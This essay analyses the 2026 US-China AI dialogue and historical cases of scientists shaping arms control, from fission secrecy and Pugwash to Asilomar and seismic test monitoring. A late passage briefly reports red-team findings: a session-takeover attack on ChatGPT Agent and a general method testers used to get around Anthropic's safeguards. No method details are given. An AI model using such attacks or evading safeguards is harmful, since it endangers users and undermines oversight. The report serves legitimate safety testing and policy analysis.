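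The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, held their first bilateral dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue by November and that the two sides would set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects what he calls "globalist regulation", according to VOA.

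US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China AI dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two governments then set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Whether that meeting took place is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is the only step in the table that deals directly with what armed forces do, but VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US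 relations* (2026), Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, with no mention of weapons. The two governments could later disagree about what they had promised, and neither could inspect the other's command systems to check.

War on the Rocks (2026), an American security magazine, classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding. Unlike arms control, the dialogue and the channel don't restrict what the two countries may build or use. They also don't let each country check on the other, which arms control normally does.

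Such measures can still prevent a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. A similar channel for AI incidents could help if one country's AI agents broke into another's power grid and the first country's government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the agency responsible would have to report the accident to its government, and the government would have to be willing to admit it.

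States that accept limited inspections may also accept broader ones later. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which were more important. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that states can expand later. The 2026 agreements between Washington and Beijing do not yet include any inspections.

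### Who would punish a great power

The United States and China would have to punish each other's breaches of an AI agreement, and the end of the INF Treaty shows how a dispute over a breach can unfold. In July 2014, the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so the evidence came from American intelligence. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own.

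The United States spent several years trying to persuade Russia to comply. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on the missile. NATO declared Russia in breach a year later. On 2 August 2019 the United States left the treaty, and Russia kept its missiles. About two weeks later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

Baker's review reports that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, including the INF Treaty's, caught the few known attempts at serious violations. The response to violations was weaker than the detection. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case supports the first claim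 better than the second. The United States waited five years, but it used some of that time to win over its allies and eventually left the treaty.

A delay of that length would be far worse for AI. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP one after another in five years. A slow response also makes cheating more attractive. If the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma about racing are yearly, a state that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 2 a year after that. If the response takes five years, the state is ahead overall for ten years. If it takes three months, the state is ahead for only six months, and few governments would risk an agreement for that. In the second game, where racing also creates a shared danger, a state that cheats gets only 2.5 a year even if nobody responds, less than the 3 it would get by complying.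 Punishment therefore matters most for governments that consider the danger small.

The parties could respond faster if they agreed on the consequences before any breach. Daley suggests closer inspections and the suspension of market access, along with monitoring during training to detect a breach before the state can copy the finished model. A government would still have to impose the penalty on a country it trades with and may fear.

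It would also need something it could still withhold. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Washington cannot threaten China with restrictions it has already imposed for other reasons, but it could offer to lift some of them in return for compliance and reimpose them after a breach. China can apply comparable pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry depends on, as it did during the 2025 trade dispute.

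Confidence-building measures are even easier to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document of 2011. The document is not legally binding, so the other states could not penalize Russia, but they learned that it no longer wanted them to have the information. If China or the United States stopped answering messages on the AI channel, the other would learn roughly the same thing about its counterpart.

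## Has coordination among scientists changed what governments do?

Governments that distrust each other's inspectors have sometimes let foreign scientists in. American seismologists set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, two years before the first inspections under the INF Treaty. Supporters of scientific coordination cite such episodes as evidence that scientists can make progress when diplomats cannot. This is true only if a government did something it would not have done anyway, which is hard to prove. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They add that many nuclear records remain classified, and that informal contacts make the scientists' achievements hard to assess. Five cases between 1939 and 1996 still allow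 a rough test.

### Keeping fission results from Germany

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that this chain reaction would make a bomb possible, and he did not want Nazi Germany to learn how many neutrons each fission released. He wanted physicists to still send their papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but to delay publication and share the results only with laboratories in friendly countries.

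Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, Szilard's colleague at Columbia University in New York, disliked the idea but agreed to hold back their papers. Two leading British physicists supported it, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot could hardly believe that everyone would keep such a pact, and as far as he knew, only two refugees were pushing for it. He had also read a news report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already published. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

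The plan was fragile because it depended on every laboratory keeping the secret. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%.

The US government did not want to impose secrecy. As late as April 1940, an admiral merely suggested to Szilard that the physicists censor themselves. They did so that summer, after two Berkeley scientists had published a step on the way to plutonium and while France was falling to the German army. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, dates Breit's proposal to April.)

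The secrecy may have greatly affected German reactor research. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, but he agreed not to publish his measurement. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the German army knew purer carbon might work but considered it too expensive, in which case the secret mattered less.

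In 1939 and 1940 Szilard's group tried to keep fission results from Germany, not to restrain the US government. The committee passed sensitive papers to selected American colleagues, and their research led to the Manhattan Project and the atomic bomb. AI scientists who withhold a dangerous method could likewise slow a foreign programme, but their own country's military might still get the method.

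### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. Their supporters' best example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, a limit lowered to one each in 1974. American scientists had come to see such defences as dangerous because a country facing them would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would cope better with the few enemy missiles that survived than with a full attack.

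Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Soviet scientists learned this reasoning from Americans they met through Pugwash and passed it on to their leaders. He worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry, so he had better evidence than participants' memories. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, traced six treaties to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But Millionshchikov had a reason to exaggerate, because he wrote the report to justify further government support (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

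Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, examines Evangelista's argument. There is strong evidence that Americans changed the mind of at least one important Soviet scientist. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. There is very little evidence of what the scientists then told Soviet leaders. The leaders may simply have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they would have given up almost nothing by signing a treaty. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's explanation, so the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most one half. Rani still counts the treaty as a major success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems generous.

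The timing raises another doubt. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defence when President Lyndon Johnson proposed them in June 1967. If the scientists persuaded the leadership, it took them more than three years after the head of their own delegation had begun to agree.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, instead traces the treaty to a national community of American experts, whose ideas the US government chose as the basis for negotiations. On this account, the experts first had to persuade their own government, and American officials could then make the argument in Moscow themselves. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives more credit to contacts between American and Soviet scientists. But he finds that the large conferences were not enough and that much depended on a small study group led on the American side by Paul Doty,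 a Harvard biochemist. The two accounts are compatible, since Soviet leaders may have taken an American proposal more seriously because their own scientists already understood the argument behind it.

Governments also tried to influence the scientists. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the US State Department at one point forbade some of its arms control advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash. The Chinese government controlled its delegation to serve the state's interests. Deciding who may attend a dialogue gives a government some control over what it hears from the participants.

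Unlike most AI rules, the ABM Treaty directly limited what armed forces could deploy. The Soviet Union still violated it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Biological Weapons Convention, also on Millionshchikov's list, did not stop a huge Soviet bioweapons programme.

### Asilomar and genetic engineering

The clearest case of scientists changing government policy comes from biology. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the request.

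In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments were postponed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. Institutions that broke them could lose their NIH funding. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a California doctor who had used recombinant DNA on patients abroad without approval.

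Scientists' direct influence on the NIH is well documented. Berg's group asked it to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it did both. Some rules would probably have come anyway, since the public was alarmed and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments in 1976. Scientists also influenced Congress, but against regulation. Members introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered private companies as well, but many biologists lobbied against them and none became law.

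The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists took part while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons network. Other US agencies adopted the NIH guidelines, but the NIH enforced them through its own grants, so it could not cut off funding to a defence ministry in the US or abroad.

### Two decades of listening for nuclear tests

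In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Governments appointed its members, mostly seismologists, to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that could also help detect underground nuclear tests. They did not have to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban. That left the most divisive question to politicians and allowed experts from both blocs to keep working after test-ban talks broke off in 1980.

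The group tested its design three times. In 1984, 37 countries used the network of the world's weather services to exchange brief reports of the signals their stations had recorded. In 1991 they also exchanged the recordings themselves. From 1995, stations sent data to a prototype international centre near Washington, many of them continuously.

Meanwhile, American and Soviet scientists had organised a more dramatic demonstration. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but US officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its test site in Kazakhstan. Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov responded that October by suggesting that a credible third party come and check.

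von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, tell what followed. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov, by then a close adviser to Gorbachev, obtained government approval over a weekend. The American team arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. It brought instruments that recorded higher frequencies than those seismologists normally used for earthquakes. Norwegian recordings from 1979 show why. At low frequencies a distant earthquake dominated the signal, but at slightly higher ones a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stood out clearly.

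In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in these events, say Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House. But the House had already passed a non-binding call for test-ban talks in February, before anyone had agreed on the stations, so the demonstration probably strengthened a majority that was already sympathetic. It did not persuade the Reagan administration or the Senate, and Congress did not pass a binding moratorium until 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and Kazakhstan had closed the test site, so American legislators had much less to fear from a halt.

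The scientists probably had more effect in Moscow. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, concludes that an international community of disarmament supporters considerably influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. After 1989 its members could promote their ideas more freely but had less success in getting them implemented. Before then, winning over one powerful leader could be enough, but that leader also had other reasons to listen, including, as Evangelista notes, the cost of the arms race. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that dozens of studies examine the influence of ideas on Soviet policy but only a few examine economic pressure. Historians may therefore have overestimated the scientists' influence because they studied it more.

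The Soviet military also kept the scientists from monitoring the most important part of its programme. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations had proved that foreigners could work near a secret site, but the military still controlled when they could take measurements.

Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994. The Group of Scientific Experts gave the diplomats a tested design, and they finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in less than three years. The treaty's 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations largely follow the group's plan. Without the group's work, governments would have taken longer to agree on verification or had to accept a weaker system, but the group did not make them want a ban. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except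 North Korea has complied since 1998, although the treaty has still not entered into force. The treaty covers only explosions, and weapons laboratories have continued their work with computers and other experiments.

### Traces of influence in AI

Historians could test Evangelista's account of Pugwash because he had seen Soviet archives. For AI, internal records are still closed, so researchers have to compare published texts and dates. This can show that scientists asked for something before governments did it, but rarely that governments acted because scientists asked.

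In March 2024, the IDAIS scientists in Beijing declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval". Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul and listed AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks. The wording is strikingly similar, but organisations that test AI had been writing about autonomous replication since 2023, so the scientists and the ministers may have drawn on the same source. The United States signed the Seoul statement and China did not, which would also be surprising if a Chinese-Western dialogue had been the main cause. The ministers also acknowledged the interim International AI Safety Report, but governments had commissioned that report themselves, and citing it did not commit them to any action.

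Company commitments are similarly hard to attribute to the scientists. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The IDAIS scientists called for red lines in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published a policy with capability thresholds, so their dialogue may have helped spread the idea but did not originate it.

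The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better evidence, because scientists wrote part of a text that a regulator now uses. Independent experts from several countries chaired the groups that drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The final version, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess risks such as losing control of a model or the model helping someone make biological weapons. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Scientists could play this role because legislators had already decided to regulate these models and needed someone to work out the details. The code has the same exemptions as the AI Act, so it does not cover military projects.

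Joint tests have so far done more to improve testing methods than to change policy. In the first exercise of the international network of AI institutes, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in how institutes run a test can change the result. A second exercise covered two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes found that people still had to check the grades AI systems gave the answers. These findings would help two countries compare test results under an agreement. No government is known to have changed a law or stopped a model because of the findings.

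Some tests of unreleased or newly released products led companies to make immediate changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute had found a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Anthropic reported that it redesigned its safeguards after British and American testers found a general method of getting around them. These are the best-documented effects of government scientists' work on AI, though the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. The companies wanted the flaws found and could correct them without negotiating with anyone.

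Politics explains governments' reactions to the UN's scientific panel better than the panel's findings do. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet published anything, so the US government was objecting to the UN's role rather than to a scientific conclusion, and better evidence is unlikely to change its position. In September the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, and later that month the leaders of 20 countries called for shared incident reports and mandatory testing. The brief may have helped them, but the incident had already alarmed governments.

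In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only limit on military AI that the American and Chinese presidents stated before 2026. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had discussed military AI since 2019, so it is plausible that their dialogue had some influence. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the dialogue could have influenced mainly China, where the records are least accessible.

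### When scientists succeed

The historical cases share several conditions, but successes alone cannot show which ones matter. Von Hippel and colleagues also describe a useful failure. American and Soviet scientists worked out how to verify the destruction of nuclear warheads without revealing their design. In a related 1989 experiment, a Soviet helicopter detected warheads on a cruiser from up to 70 metres away. A third method, which estimates how much plutonium a reactor has produced from traces in its graphite, proved accurate when an American laboratory tested it, but no arms control agreement has used it so far.

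| Case | Access to officials | Did governments already want a rule? | Time to a government decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | Weak | No | None, since journals acted after about 16 months |
| Missile defence | Good in both capitals | Increasingly from the late 1960s | 15 years from the first Pugwash conference |
| Recombinant DNA | Good, because the NIH funded the scientists | The NIH did | 2 years from the call for a pause |
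| Stations near Semipalatinsk | Very good in Moscow, weak in the White House | Moscow did, Washington did not | 6 years to the American moratorium |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Governments appointed the members | Not until the 1990s | 20 years to the treaty |
| Warhead verification | Good | No | No agreement so far |

All six cases involved a fairly narrow technical question, so a narrow question alone does not produce an agreement. The work on warheads shows that good access is not enough either. The clearest difference between the cases that led to an agreement and those that didn't is whether a government with the power to act already wanted a rule. Adler and Haas (1992) similarly argue in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create.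 Six cases are too few to prove this, and I doubt a few more would settle it, because governments rarely record why they changed their minds.

Scientists can still affect what happens once a government is willing. At a workshop in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Soviet economy was collapsing, so the minister already needed money. Russia and the United States later carried out the idea with 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion.

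It is uncertain whether Chinese AI scientists have the access that Velikhov had. In 2024, Xi publicly answered a letter from Andrew Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, which is a sign of esteem but does not show that he takes Yao's advice on AI risks. Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience applies to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were special because they were rare, whereas contacts between Chinese and American researchers are common. The Soviet economy was also in relative decline, so restraint saved money that the leadership badly needed. China's economy is much stronger, and its leaders may see AI as a source of economic growth.

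The biggest difference between AI verification and the work on nuclear tests is the time available. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first worldwide trial and another eleven to reach the third. That pace was workable because an explosion of one kiloton shook the ground as strongly in 1995 as it had in 1976. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, is falling. If it fell threefold every year for eight years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.5 × 10²². The 10,000 chips from the earlier examples could train it in about an hour instead of 290 days. The trend may well slow before then, but a system designed around today's large training runs could be out of date before its first full trial.

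The NIH issued its guidelines two years after Berg's letter, which is a more encouraging precedent for speed. It could move quickly because it needed no treaty and already paid for much of the research. A government could similarly require its civilian laboratories to pass agreed AI tests before giving them computing time or research money. The seismologists' example is more relevant to a treaty between rivals. They did most of their work when no one was negotiating a complete ban, so the design was ready when governments finally wanted one.
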